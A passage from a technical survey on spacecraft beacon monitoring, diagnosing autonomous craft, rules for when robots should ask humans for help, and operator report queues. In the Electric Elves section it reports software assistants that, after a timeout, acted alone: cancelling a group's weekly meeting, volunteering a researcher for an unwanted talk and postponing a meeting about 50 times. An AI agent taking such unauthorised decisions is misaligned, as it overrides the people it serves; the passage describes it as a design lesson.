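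The software monitored 76 channels, including 35 temperatures and 22 power readings. Sherwood and colleagues recommend that the engineers responsible for each subsystem choose its channels and limits, because they know the hardware and are more likely to use the software in a crisis if they helped set it up.

### Tests and false alarms

The validation report lists tone tests on 12 dates between 6 January and 27 April 1999. In the first, the ground station detected all four tones, with a detection time of five minutes. Most of the other tests also worked. High winds and computer trouble interrupted one session, although the station still made several detections at very low signal levels. In another, the predicted radio frequency was wrong by about 4.5 kHz and nobody had entered the correction, so the tones did not appear at the expected frequency. A third failed because the commands never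 reached the spacecraft.

Three tests in April came closest to real use. Onboard software selected the tone, and the engineer running the detector did not know which to expect. Each time the detector found the 25 kHz tone for "interesting", so these tests show little about how well the software chose between levels of urgency. The team never tested the most important level in flight. The software that would have sent the urgent tone when the spacecraft entered standby was aboard, but the team never enabled it.

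The team aimed to detect at least 95% of tones and to choose the right tone at least 95% of the time in urgent conditions. Its report gives no measured rate for either, and a dozen sessions were too few to establish one, since showing a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. The team declared the technology fully validated in July 1999, which is fair if it means that every part had worked in space.

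An engineer also had to enter a frequency offset by hand to keep the signal within the recorded band, because the spacecraft's oscillator changed frequency with temperature. After a navigation turn, the oscillator needed about four hours to settle. DeCoste and colleagues concluded that an automatic system would have to record at least three times the bandwidth or find a better way to predict the frequency.

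The experiment also tried adaptive limits, which a statistical model learned from normal data. In past data from the solar panels' temperature sensors, these limits followed a gradual drift over 81 days much more closely than the fixed limits did. In a ground test, the same method detected a heater switching on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, without being programmed to detect this. In flight, limited memory restricted the method to ten temperature sensors. It raised three alarms during the main mission. Navigation turns caused two false alarms, and the team had not explained the third alarm when it wrote its report.

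### How much tracking would tones save?

The savings are a projection for Deep Space 1's extended mission, because the main mission did not rely on tones. The plan without tones was an eight-hour telemetry session each Monday and a four-hour midweek check, or 48 hours every four weeks. Half-hour tone sessions would replace the midweek checks, and the team expected that it could also drop up to half of the Monday sessions. That would reduce the total to 18 hours and save 30 hours, or $18,248, every four weeks.

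More than half of that saving depends on dropping the Monday sessions. Replacing only the midweek checks would save 14 hours, or about $8,500. But the estimate uses the same hourly rate, around $608, for tone and telemetry sessions, so it doesn't include any benefit from smaller antennas. It also omits the engineers' time, which the team expected to be a substantial further saving.

A tone can save antenna time only if the network can supply an antenna when the tone indicates that one is needed. The mission had no funding to demonstrate automatic scheduling, so after a worrying tone somebody would have had to request a session by hand. The notification system was more flexible and could use email for routine tones, a pager for significant ones and perhaps a synthesised voice call for emergencies. Someone had to acknowledge every message, and a fully automatic version would keep contacting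 people from a list of team members until one of them did.

The ion engine could be off for days without ruining the mission, but other faults leave much less time to respond. A report published alongside *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 1999) describes a navigation software fault about 17 hours before the spacecraft flew past the asteroid Braille. Recovery normally took a day or two, but the team completed it in little more than three hours. If the spacecraft had sent only a weekly tone, the team would probably have learned of the fault after the flyby.

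### New Horizons

Deep Space 1 sent tones almost every week from June 1999 to May 2000. New Horizons, which NASA launched towards Pluto in January 2006, has used the method the longest. The spacecraft spent most of the journey in hibernation, spinning slowly with much of its equipment off while a computer monitored its health. When the first hibernation began in 2007, SpaceNews reported that a "green" tone would mean all was well and a "red" one would mean the spacecraft needed help. It called New Horizons the first mission to use hibernation and the accompanying beacon mode operationally.

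Lakdawalla (2007) reported that the network would check New Horizons' tone twice a week at first. The checks later became weekly. According to the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), which leads the mission, the spacecraft hibernated for 1,873 days between mid-2007 and late 2014, about two-thirds of its flight time. It did so in 18 periods, the longest lasting 202 days. Johns Hopkins APL, which operates the spacecraft, explained in 2014 that commands stored on board woke it two or three times a year for checks, course corrections and rehearsals.

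New Horizons was still using the method in 2025 and 2026. NASA (2026) reports that the spacecraft woke on 23 June 2026 after 321 days, its longest hibernation, and that every weekly tone had been green. During a 2017 hibernation, it had also sent health data about once a month, but this time operators retrieved no data until it woke. By then its signal took 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth from about 9.5 billion kilometres away. A fault just after a tone could therefore have gone unnoticed for more than a week.

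That is a reasonable risk for a spacecraft with little switched on and nothing scheduled for months. The run of roughly 46 green tones, after which the spacecraft proved healthy, is good evidence that the link works and raises few false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that the software would catch a fault, because there may not have been one. The Spacewriter's *New Horizons Sends Signals from the Void* (2018) mentions that green tones had outnumbered "reddish ones" over the mission, but doesn't give counts or explain what the reddish ones indicated.

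A regular green tone also makes silence easier to interpret. NASA considered a cheaper system for SIRTF, an infrared telescope, with a single tone that meant "help". Checking for it every two hours would have cut the longest wait for news of a fault from 12 hours, the time between regular contacts, to 2. But if no tone arrived, the telescope might be fine or might be too badly damaged to transmit. Sherwood and colleagues suggest that silence can be acceptable for a while, since an autonomous spacecraft may have more important tasks than confirming its health, but not indefinitely. Operators therefore need a record of past tones and the time since the last one.

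### What a tone leaves out

Operators who see only a tone lose the readings they would use to notice a slow trend or work out what has failed. Fixed limits can miss a battery's slow decline that an engineer checking the data weekly might have spotted. Operators who rarely see normal readings may also be slow to recognise strange ones.

DeCoste and colleagues have a reasonable answer on trends. Ground staff usually set alarm limits for the worst case, and wide limits can hide a problem even when all the data arrive. Software that applies tighter limits to each activity, or follows a gradual drift, may detect a change sooner than a person reading charts. But, as with monthly retraining, a limit that follows a drift closely could also adjust to a slow fault and fail to flag it. Deep Space 1 did not really test this approach, because adaptive limits covered only ten sensors.

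The reply is weaker on diagnosis. The flight team did not rely on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition. Each episode held only ten samples, two minutes apart, because the team feared that a channel with repeated alarms would overflow the telemetry buffer. The planned update would take 20 samples, six seconds apart, and limit how many episodes one channel could produce. It would show a sudden fault in much more detail but less of a slow one, because the samples would cover about two minutes instead of nearly twenty. The summaries also recorded a sensor's highest and lowest values only if its reading had crossed a limit, whereas the fault-protection software could track them continuously.

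Some of the obstacles were on the ground. The team built its own database, which couldn't handle even simple requests, such as finding every episode on one channel, and its display tools were at first available only on its own workstation. On the spacecraft, a redesign 18 months before launch had separated the tone software from fault protection, which had more sophisticated rules and could check several sensors together before identifying a fault. The team advised future missions to integrate the two programs completely and use the same detection methods in both, so that the summary would contain the data behind a fault response.

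Planned missions to Europa and Pluto were expected to send home only about 5% of their engineering data. To fill some of the remaining gaps, the team proposed keeping a compressed history on board, which operators could request if a summary left questions open. This would help them diagnose a problem if the spacecraft could still transmit and the problem could wait, but it would not help them notice a trend that had given them no reason to ask.

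### Working out what an autonomous spacecraft did

Diagnosis gets harder when the spacecraft also makes its own plans. On a conventional mission, engineers know the command sequence and can compare the telemetry with one predicted outcome. An autonomous craft may have many acceptable outcomes, so behaviour that looks wrong could be a sensible response to something engineers don't know about. To check, they may need the images that a detector analysed or the information that a planner used each time it revised the schedule. The slow radio links that make autonomy attractive may not have the capacity to send this data.

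*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes tools that a JPL team designed for this problem and tried on an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Two of the six participants came from the research team and already knew the scenario, and the other four worked on JPL flight projects. Over three days, they chose observations, studied simulated outcomes and interpreted the data that came back. The tools were click-through mock-ups, which a facilitator operated at their request.

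The participants began with news of an unexpected plume on Triton. They planned a follow-up that the spacecraft would carry out only if its software found the plume still active, although this could take time from observations already planned. The spacecraft found and photographed the plume, but because the researchers had added a camera reset to the scenario, it captured only the lower-priority of the features in the original plan. Someone who saw only the list of pictures might think the planner had ignored its priorities.

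Participants compared the returned data with groups of predicted outcomes to work out what had happened. A spacecraft engineer thought switching between predictions could suggest, before the full record arrived, which plan the software had chosen. Participants mostly used timelines and largely ignored a diagram of how tasks depended on one another, perhaps because the plan was simple.

The forecasts also changed how people negotiated. One scientist objected when a new observation cut the chance of completing an existing one from almost 100% to 70%. The group had argued as if capturing all three plumes were impossible, and another scientist was annoyed to learn late in the process that the plan had a 2% chance of doing so. Some scientists wanted the detailed forecast, based on 10,000 simulated runs, at the start. The group ranked the observations instead of deciding which to include and left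 the cutoff to the spacecraft, so, as the autonomy engineer put it, "we're never really sure what's in and out".

Castano and colleagues call the findings broadly favourable, and participants generally completed their tasks. But the study collected discussions and journal entries rather than scores, and didn't measure how often people reconstructed a decision correctly, how long they took or whether they would have done worse with existing tools. Because a third of the participants also came from the project itself, the study is best read as a useful design exercise.

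The team was also developing software to infer information missing from the telemetry. It represents the spacecraft as a network of unknown quantities, linked by rules about how they affect one another. Suppose a magnetic field reading jumps and then returns to normal. The software tests two explanations, that the field changed and that the sensor failed, and favours the one with the smaller total mismatch between the rules and the measurements. It can assess a possible plume in the same way, by testing whether the plume existed and whether the detector was using the threshold that operators had commanded.

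This could show operators which explanations fit the data and how likely each one is. But like Khushiyant's drone software, it can compare only the explanations engineers have modelled, so it could misdiagnose an unfamiliar fault. The team did not test that risk in the study because it had not yet connected the inference software to the screens operators would use.

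## When should a robot ask for help instead of carrying on?

A robot can often keep working after it sends a report, but when it asks for help, its task may stop until somebody answers. The reporting threshold does not include that lost time, so requests for help need a separate rule.

Whether a robot should ask for help depends partly on whether a person would do any better. The simplest design ignores this and has the robot ask whenever it is unsure. A robot in a dusty tunnel may not know which fork to take, but an operator looking at the same picture may not know either. A robot that is 95% sure which of two valves to close could still benefit from asking if the operator has a drawing that shows the right one. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists several rules that earlier researchers had tried. One handed control to a person whenever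 uncertainty was high, and another did so only when the expected result was better than if the robot acted alone.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the robot's chance of success alone and h its chance of success with help. Failure costs L, interrupting a person costs c, and each minute of waiting costs d. If the answer takes t minutes, the robot should ask when

(h − p)L > c + dt.

The left side is the average loss that help prevents, and the right side is the price of getting it.

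Suppose a Mars rover has a 90% chance of crossing a patch of sand safely, and a driver on Earth could raise this to 98% by choosing a better route. If getting stuck counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the driver's help reduces the expected loss by 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 units. An interruption counts as a loss of 5 units, and the answer takes 44 minutes, about the longest round trip for a radio signal to Mars (in practice the driver would also need time to think). If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 1 unit, the total loss from asking is 49 units, so the rover should ask. If the rover is losing useful daylight and each minute adds 2 units, the total is 93, so the rover should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is about 1.7 units a minute.

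Now suppose a second rover has only a 60% chance of crossing, but the driver could raise it to just 63%. Help is worth 30, so this rover should not ask even at the lower waiting cost, although it is much less certain than the first. (It should probably look for another way round.)

The answer depends heavily on h, which designers rarely measure. If the driver could raise the first rover's chance to only 94%, help would be worth 40 and asking would no longer be worthwhile at either waiting penalty. The driver may also fail to reply. If the rover then crosses alone after waiting the full 44 minutes, the expected benefit of asking is proportional to the chance of a reply. With a waiting penalty of 1 unit a minute, that chance must exceed 61% for asking to be worthwhile.

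The rule also assumes that waiting causes a steady loss and does not change p or h. If the robot can do other work while it waits, d is close to zero, but in an emergency d may be so high that the robot should not wait at all.

### Asking as a third option

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a similar calculation for office software. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

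LookOut can act, ask or do nothing. The value of each choice depends on whether the user wants the calendar, and the program picks the choice with the highest average value. Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants the calendar and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores the reverse. Asking scores 0.8 in both cases, because the user gets the right result after a small interruption. If g is the probability that the user wants the calendar, acting scores g on average and doing nothing scores 1 − g. LookOut should therefore do nothing when g is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

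If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, the range in which the program should ask narrows to confidence levels between 0.4 and 0.6. If the question is worth 0.5, that range disappears and the program should act on its best guess. Whether to ask therefore depends on what the user is doing as well as on how confident the program is.

The timing of an offer or question also matters. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready to open a calendar when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew. That is fine for a calendar, but a robot stuck in sand may still need help after its question goes unanswered.

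### What happens when a robot asks too often

*Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) applied shared initiative to remote driving. In its model, the robot is a peer that can make requests, and it treats the human as "an imprecise, limited source of information", much like a noisy sensor. This change of perspective was useful because engineers already know they have to model a sensor's errors and limits.

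Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, describe a later study in which eight volunteers each spent about an hour using a handheld computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. A small light blinked when the robot had a question. The researchers triggered some questions by feeding in false sensor readings or by secretly stalling the motors with a remote emergency stop.

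Some drivers stopped to answer the robot's questions, while others put them off for long periods, especially in tight spaces. Some questions expired before the driver noticed them. Three drivers checked the robot's log of questions when the researchers reminded them, but they rarely looked at it again.

The drivers' answers also varied. When a simulated rise in temperature stopped the robot, it asked for a new safety limit. One driver raised the limit slightly and expected another question later. Another set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". This was less reckless than it sounds, because the researchers had said that the robot would suggest only values it considered safe. Still, an answer given to stop the robot from asking again is worth much less than one the driver has thought about.

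Repeated questions caused the most problems. The robot stopped and asked about its battery whenever the voltage fell below a limit. Because the voltage fluctuated during sharp turns, the robot kept asking the same question. One driver compared the messages to spam and ignored them. Another stopped answering until the robot would no longer move. Averaging the voltage over a longer period would probably have prevented many of these questions.

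A needless question makes the next interruption more disruptive and the next answer less reliable, so c and h in the rule depend on how the robot has behaved so far. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The study had no comparison group without questions, and the researchers kept asking the drivers to explain their actions, which may have made the robot's questions more irritating. Fong and colleagues also found that the questions helped novices understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied because they got tired of answering, but they said the questions helped them keep track of what the system was doing.

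### Planning for no answer

Scerri and colleagues encountered the problem of unanswered requests in their own office. Electric Elves was a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. The first version learned from past choices when to let its user decide, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people at a meeting sat wondering whether the user was coming.

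The team added a five-minute limit, after which the software made the decision itself. This helped, but the software still made mistakes. It wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when one request timed out, volunteered a researcher for a presentation he didn't want to give, and postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The same limit applied to every decision, even though a bad guess about the weekly meeting affected the whole group.

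The team replaced the fixed limit with plans that it called transfer-of-control strategies. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then passes the decision to the agent, the software assistant. If the human's decision has quality Q_H, the agent's has quality Q_A and waiting until time t costs W(t), the expected value of handing over until time T is

∫₀ᵀ f(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)][Q_A − W(T)].

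f(t) describes how likely an answer is at time t, and F(T) is the chance of an answer by time T. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where no answer comes and the agent has to decide. This simplified version treats the quality of each decision as constant, but in the full model it can change as people or software learn more.

Scerri and colleagues showed that the agent should eventually take control back if the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's decision. But if the harm from delay builds up at a steady rate, and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, then waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

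A long silence often means that the operator has left or the link has failed, so an answer becomes less likely as the robot waits. Waiting can also become riskier as a battery drains or a deadline approaches. A designer should base the time limit for a reply on these changes rather than on a round number such as five minutes.

Whether to ask also depends on how the request reaches someone. Users of Electric Elves took about five minutes to answer at a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. With the first rover's penalties of 5 per interruption and 2 per minute of waiting, and the same benefit of 80, a request to the workstation would carry a total penalty of 15 and be worth sending. A request to the handheld would carry a penalty of 125, so the software should decide alone.

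A strategy can also include an action that gives the person more time to reply, such as postponing a meeting. A robot might back away from a slope or move to a spot where it can recharge, which would lower d while it waits. In the model, extra time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because it helps little if the person is almost certain to reply soon or unlikely to reply at all.

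The group used the new system for more than six months and reported that it made many thousands of sensible decisions about when to hand over control. Users could also forbid certain actions or insist on others, whatever the calculation recommended. That safeguard would matter more on a spacecraft, where a mistake can do more harm than disrupting a meeting. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of a space robot must specify what it may do on its own when help does not arrive in time.

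### KnowNo and calibrated uncertainty

These rules need a trustworthy estimate of how likely the robot is to be right. This estimate became harder to get once engineers began planning robots' next steps with large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can give wrong answers with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical solution called KnowNo. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how many possible answers to keep. The team, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, says it was the first to apply this method to planning with language.

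Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The LLM writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The LLM then gives each option a probability.

These probabilities may be badly off, so the researchers first collect a calibration set, typically 400 scenarios in which they have labelled the right step. For each scenario, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the LLM gave the right step. To aim for a success rate of 1 − ε, the software sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q in a new scenario.

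For a target of 85% and 400 scenarios, the software would take the 341st score. (The team used a slightly stricter setting to be 99% confident in the result from one calibration set.) If the score is 0.7, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. If it gives them 85% and 10%, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

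KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least the target share of tasks, averaged over new scenarios of the same kind as the calibration set. The guarantee holds even if the LLM predicts poorly, because the robot then asks for help more often. In the kitchen tests, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model. With OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, it still met its target for choosing the right step but asked for help in 86% of cases.

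An average can hide a bad record on rare, dangerous instructions. The guarantee also assumes that the LLM has a correct description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. The second assumption clearly mattered in the kitchen, where the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed the task only 76% of the time.

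Without help, the robot completed 51% of the kitchen tasks. Asking in 67% of cases therefore raised its success rate by 25 percentage points, or about 37 points per request. Under the ask-or-continue rule, asking is worthwhile if the burden of a request is less than 0.37L. A simpler method, which added up the LLM's probabilities without calibration, had to ask in 81% of cases to choose equally good plans.

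KnowNo does not make that comparison itself, because it takes no account of how long an answer will take or how much harm a mistake would do. At a given setting, it treats misplacing a soda can the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. It also minimises the average number of options it presents rather than the number of times it interrupts the operator. In a test where the robot sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly hidden preferences, it needed help at some point in 92% of trials, which is too often for one operator to supervise many robots.

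The method works best when the instruction is ambiguous, because the person knows what they meant and h is close to 1. In the dusty tunnel, KnowNo would detect the robot's uncertainty but not whether the operator knew any better. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by combining the LLM's confidence with a measure of whether an action is feasible. This should help with steps that sound sensible but the robot can't perform, though it still measures the robot's confidence and not the value of a person's advice.

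### Learning when help is useful

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to estimate both. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, they trained an alert policy for robots that explore difficult terrain. When such a robot gets stuck, an operator can place a waypoint on its map to guide it out. The policy repeatedly decides whether to alert the operator or let the robot continue.

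The software decides whether to alert or continue using the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. One part of the network estimates the long-run value of each option, and the policy picks the option with the higher value. Two other parts predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an intervention. Learning to make these predictions shapes the information that the whole network uses, though the predictions don't trigger alerts directly.

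The team trained the policy on records from 134 simulated missions, with extra interventions generated by a model of human operators. The policy gained 6 to 11 points for an alert if the operator intervened and the robot then explored new ground, and lost 1 point if the intervention produced no progress. The training therefore penalizes a wasted interruption only lightly, and a mission with a busy operator would need a larger penalty.

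A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself anyway. To check this, the team replayed 40 randomly chosen moments in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is close to a direct measurement of h − p, in units of ground covered, although the operators were simulated too.

The team compared the policy with three alternatives over 100 simulated runs. The operators were modelled on experts in half the runs and on novices in the other half. The fixed-limit rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score rule sent one when the robot's predicted progress was low without help and high enough with it. LinUCB, a standard learning method, chose the action with the higher estimated reward, after adding a bonus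 for actions it had less data on.

| Alert rule | Area, expert model (m²) | Area, novice model (m²) | Recovery time, expert / novice (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 199.0 | 189.7 | 70.5 / 100.6 |
| Score rule | 218.6 | 205.4 | 43.8 / 63.5 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 38.7 / 56.7 |
| Learned policy | 232.0 | 217.0 | 29.1 / 41.2 |

The learned policy did best on every measure, but LinUCB achieved most of the same gain in explored area over fixed limits. With novice operators, a version that predicted only the robot's own progress explored 215.9 square metres, almost as much as the full policy. A version that predicted only the value of help explored 203.8, and one with neither prediction explored 198.6. Predicting when the robot would fail alone therefore seems to have mattered more for the total area, although the full policy had a clear advantage in progress during the ten seconds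 after an alert.

The team then asked 20 people to supervise a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor site. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed limits and one with the learned policy. They also had to check objects the robot detected, so they couldn't watch its movements all the time.

| Average result | No alerts | Fixed limits | Learned policy | p-value |
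|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 | < 0.001 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 | 0.042 |
| Alert success rate | – | 47% | 63% | 0.048 |
| Area per alert (m²) | – | 49.8 | 73.1 | 0.016 |
| Recovery time (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 | 0.056 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 0.331 |
| Usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 | 0.850 |

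With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts than with fixed limits. Recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness did not differ statistically significantly. Trust was slightly higher with fixed limits, possibly by chance (p = 0.331). Jiang and colleagues suggest the reason may be that people find an alert easier to understand when it follows an obvious sign, such as the robot stopping.

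The results for area and workload are the most convincing, because they are the only two of the study's eight measures that would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. But area per alert rises automatically when a robot sends fewer alerts, even if the alerts are no better. The success rate has a similar problem. An alert counted as successful if the operator intervened and the robot made progress before the next alert, and fewer alerts leave more time for that.

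An interruption can save effort. People reported a lower workload with either kind of alert than with none, and some explained that alerts let them concentrate on checking objects instead of watching the robot. The cost c of an interruption is therefore lower for an operator who would otherwise have to watch the robot constantly than for one who could safely ignore it.

Most participants were novices, so the outdoor test provides little evidence about experienced operators, who might notice trouble sooner or give better directions. It also covered only one task at one site and did not include the score rule or LinUCB. The test is good evidence that the learned policy beat fixed limits there, but it does not show that a robot needs such an elaborate policy.

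Recovery took seconds in the outdoor test, and the simulated operators had answered immediately. The policy was therefore not trained to account for a 44-minute wait for a reply, and it would need new training for a distant spacecraft. Jiang and colleagues also plan to study several robots competing for an operator's attention, where the penalty for one robot's request would include the delay it causes the others.

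## How are reports queued, and which one should a person see first?

When an operator serves only one robot, the robot can treat the operator's reply time as fixed when deciding whether to ask for help. When an operator serves several, how long a robot waits for a reply depends on what the others have already sent. Designers then have to decide how much work to give the operator and which report the operator should see first.

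### How busy can one operator be?

The arrival rate is the number of reports that come in per hour, and the handling time is how long the operator spends on each one. Multiplying them gives the utilisation, the share of the operator's time that reports take up. An operator who averages two minutes per report can answer 30 an hour, so if 20 arrive an hour, the utilisation is 67%.

The textbook model of a single-operator queue assumes that reports arrive independently and at random, and that many take a short time to handle while a few take very long. If λ reports arrive per hour and the operator can handle μ per hour, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

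| Reports per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |
| Above 30 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 to 27 reports an hour adds 35% more work but more than triples the average wait for an answer. Reports arrive at random, so they sometimes bunch up, and an operator can't use quiet periods to work ahead. Some reports also wait much longer than average. When 27 reports arrive an hour and the operator answers them in order of arrival, about one in 20 waits more than an hour for an answer.

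Some of this delay comes from variation in handling times. If every report took exactly two minutes to handle, the average at 27 reports an hour would be 11 minutes instead of 20, so a more uniform report format could help even if it saved no work. Two operators can also reduce the average from 20 minutes to about 10.5 by drawing from one queue of 54 reports an hour instead of each having their own queue of 27, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

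A busy operator also recovers slowly from a surge. Suppose an operator can handle 30 reports an hour, and 40 arrive in one hour. If the rate then drops back to 20 an hour, the operator clears the extra ten in about an hour. If it drops back to 27, clearing them takes more than three hours. An operator who is busy 90% of the time, as at 27 reports an hour, therefore has very little spare capacity for an emergency.

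### Which report comes first?

Suppose three reports reach an operator within a few seconds of each other, and each one adds to the total loss every minute until the operator has dealt with it.

| Report, in order of arrival | Loss per minute of delay | Handling time | Loss per minute ÷ handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey robot has lost its position | 2 | 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| Possible air leak | 6 | 12 minutes | 0.5 |
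| Robot blocking a hatch | 4 | 2 minutes | 2.0 |

The operator could handle the reports in the order they arrived, start with the most urgent one (the highest loss per minute), or start with the one with the highest delay cost per minute of handling (last column).

| Rule | Order | Loss from each, in that order | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Survey, leak, hatch | 20 + 132 + 96 | 248 |
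| Most urgent first | Leak, hatch, survey | 72 + 56 + 48 | 176 |
| Delay cost per minute of handling | Hatch, leak, survey | 8 + 84 + 48 | 140 |

The operator works for 24 minutes in every case, but the total loss varies by a factor of almost two. Urgency order puts the leak first, so the hatch waits 12 minutes, at a loss of 48. Clearing the hatch first delays the leak by only two minutes, at a loss of 12. The same comparison works for any two reports, so ordering by the last column gives the smallest total loss when losses build up steadily and every report needs the operator. This is called Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper on scheduling.

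First-come order is reasonable when the reports are much alike or nobody can tell them apart before opening them. Its fairness matters to people in a shop but has no value in itself for robots. Smith's rule requires estimates of the loss per minute and the handling time, and a robot may be wrong about either. If a report may be a false alarm, its loss per minute should also be multiplied by the probability that the fault is real. For example, a suspected fault that would cause a loss of 100 a minute but has a 5% chance of being real counts as 5, which would put it behind the leak in urgency order.

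Deadlines can override the rule. If the leak would make the module unusable after 13 minutes, the operator should deal with it first, because clearing the hatch first would delay finishing with the leak until 14 minutes. In heavy traffic, a low-ranked report may never reach the front of the queue. Software can raise a report's rank as it ages. This makes the total somewhat worse, but the software probably should do it, because the robot's first, low estimate of the report's importance may be out of date.

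### How long should the operator spend on each report?

These rules treat the handling time as given, but an operator can look at a photograph for ten seconds or ten minutes. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013) model this choice for a drone that patrols several regions and sends evidence to one operator, who decides whether each region contains an anomaly. Their software tells the operator how long to spend on each report.

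The operator's accuracy follows the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. Evidence drifts towards the right answer at a steady average rate, with random noise on top, and when time runs out the operator picks the side that the evidence favours. Accuracy then rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The slow start comes from what the operator already believed. Someone who is 80% sure that a region is clear, and has good grounds for it, will be right 80% of the time without looking, and a few seconds of weak evidence will rarely change the answer. (With no prior leaning, the same equations give a curve that is steepest at the start.)

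Reports lose value while they wait. In the model, the net value of spending t minutes on a report is the report's importance multiplied by the operator's accuracy, minus t multiplied by the combined rate at which all the reports in the queue lose value. Because new reports may arrive during that time, the software uses the average of the combined rates at the start and end.

In an invented example, a right answer is worth 100, and each report in the queue, including the one a person is reviewing, loses 2.5 a minute. For simplicity, no new reports arrive.

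| Minutes spent | Chance of a right answer | Net value, 1 report in queue | Net value, 3 reports | Net value, 5 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 62% | 59.5 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 88% | 80.5 | 65.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 84 | 64 | 44 |
| 5 | 96% | 83.5 | 58.5 | 33.5 |

With nothing else waiting, the operator should take four minutes. With three reports in the queue, three minutes is best, because a fourth would add six points of accuracy but lose 7.5 to delay. With five, the operator should skip the report and go with the 60% guess. The best time drops from three minutes to none, with nothing in between, because the first minute adds almost no accuracy. An operator with a backlog would therefore do better to skip some reports and examine the rest properly than to glance at each one for a minute.

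How long the operator should spend on a report depends as much on its importance as on the length of the queue. If a right answer about a possible leak were worth 1,000, the operator should spend at least five minutes on it even with five reports in the queue. The operator should skip reports where the answer matters little, or where the picture is so poor that looking longer hardly helps. Skipping also needs a safe default, such as having the robot take a better picture and report again, because a skipped report that vanishes from the screen is a miss.

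Srivastava and colleagues keep the queue in first-come order, so their software chooses how long the operator spends on each report, not which one to open. It also feeds the operator's answers into the cumulative-sum tests that guide the drone's patrol, so a mistaken answer can change which reports arrive next. To use the model, a control room would need accuracy curves for its own staff and kinds of report, and would have to allow for fatigue, which flattens the curves.

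Operators may also not look where the software directs them. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched six video feeds of two robots at work, then asked them why their gaze had moved. Some gaze patterns were common to several people, while others varied with the person and the scene. The study covers only two robots on video, but it suggests that one robot's conspicuous movements could draw an operator's attention away from another robot's more important report. The researchers hope designers will eventually adapt robots' behavior to the operator's habits.

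### When robots can answer their own questions

Smith's rule ranks each report using facts about that report alone. This works in the example because all three reports needed the operator. But a robot can often keep looking for an answer while it waits, and when it can, no ranking of this kind is always best. Wang, Liu and Wang proved this for software agents that share one person in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026).

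In this model, each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search its records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can do either while a question to the person is waiting. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model adds up penalties for delays, searches, interruptions and use of the person's time.

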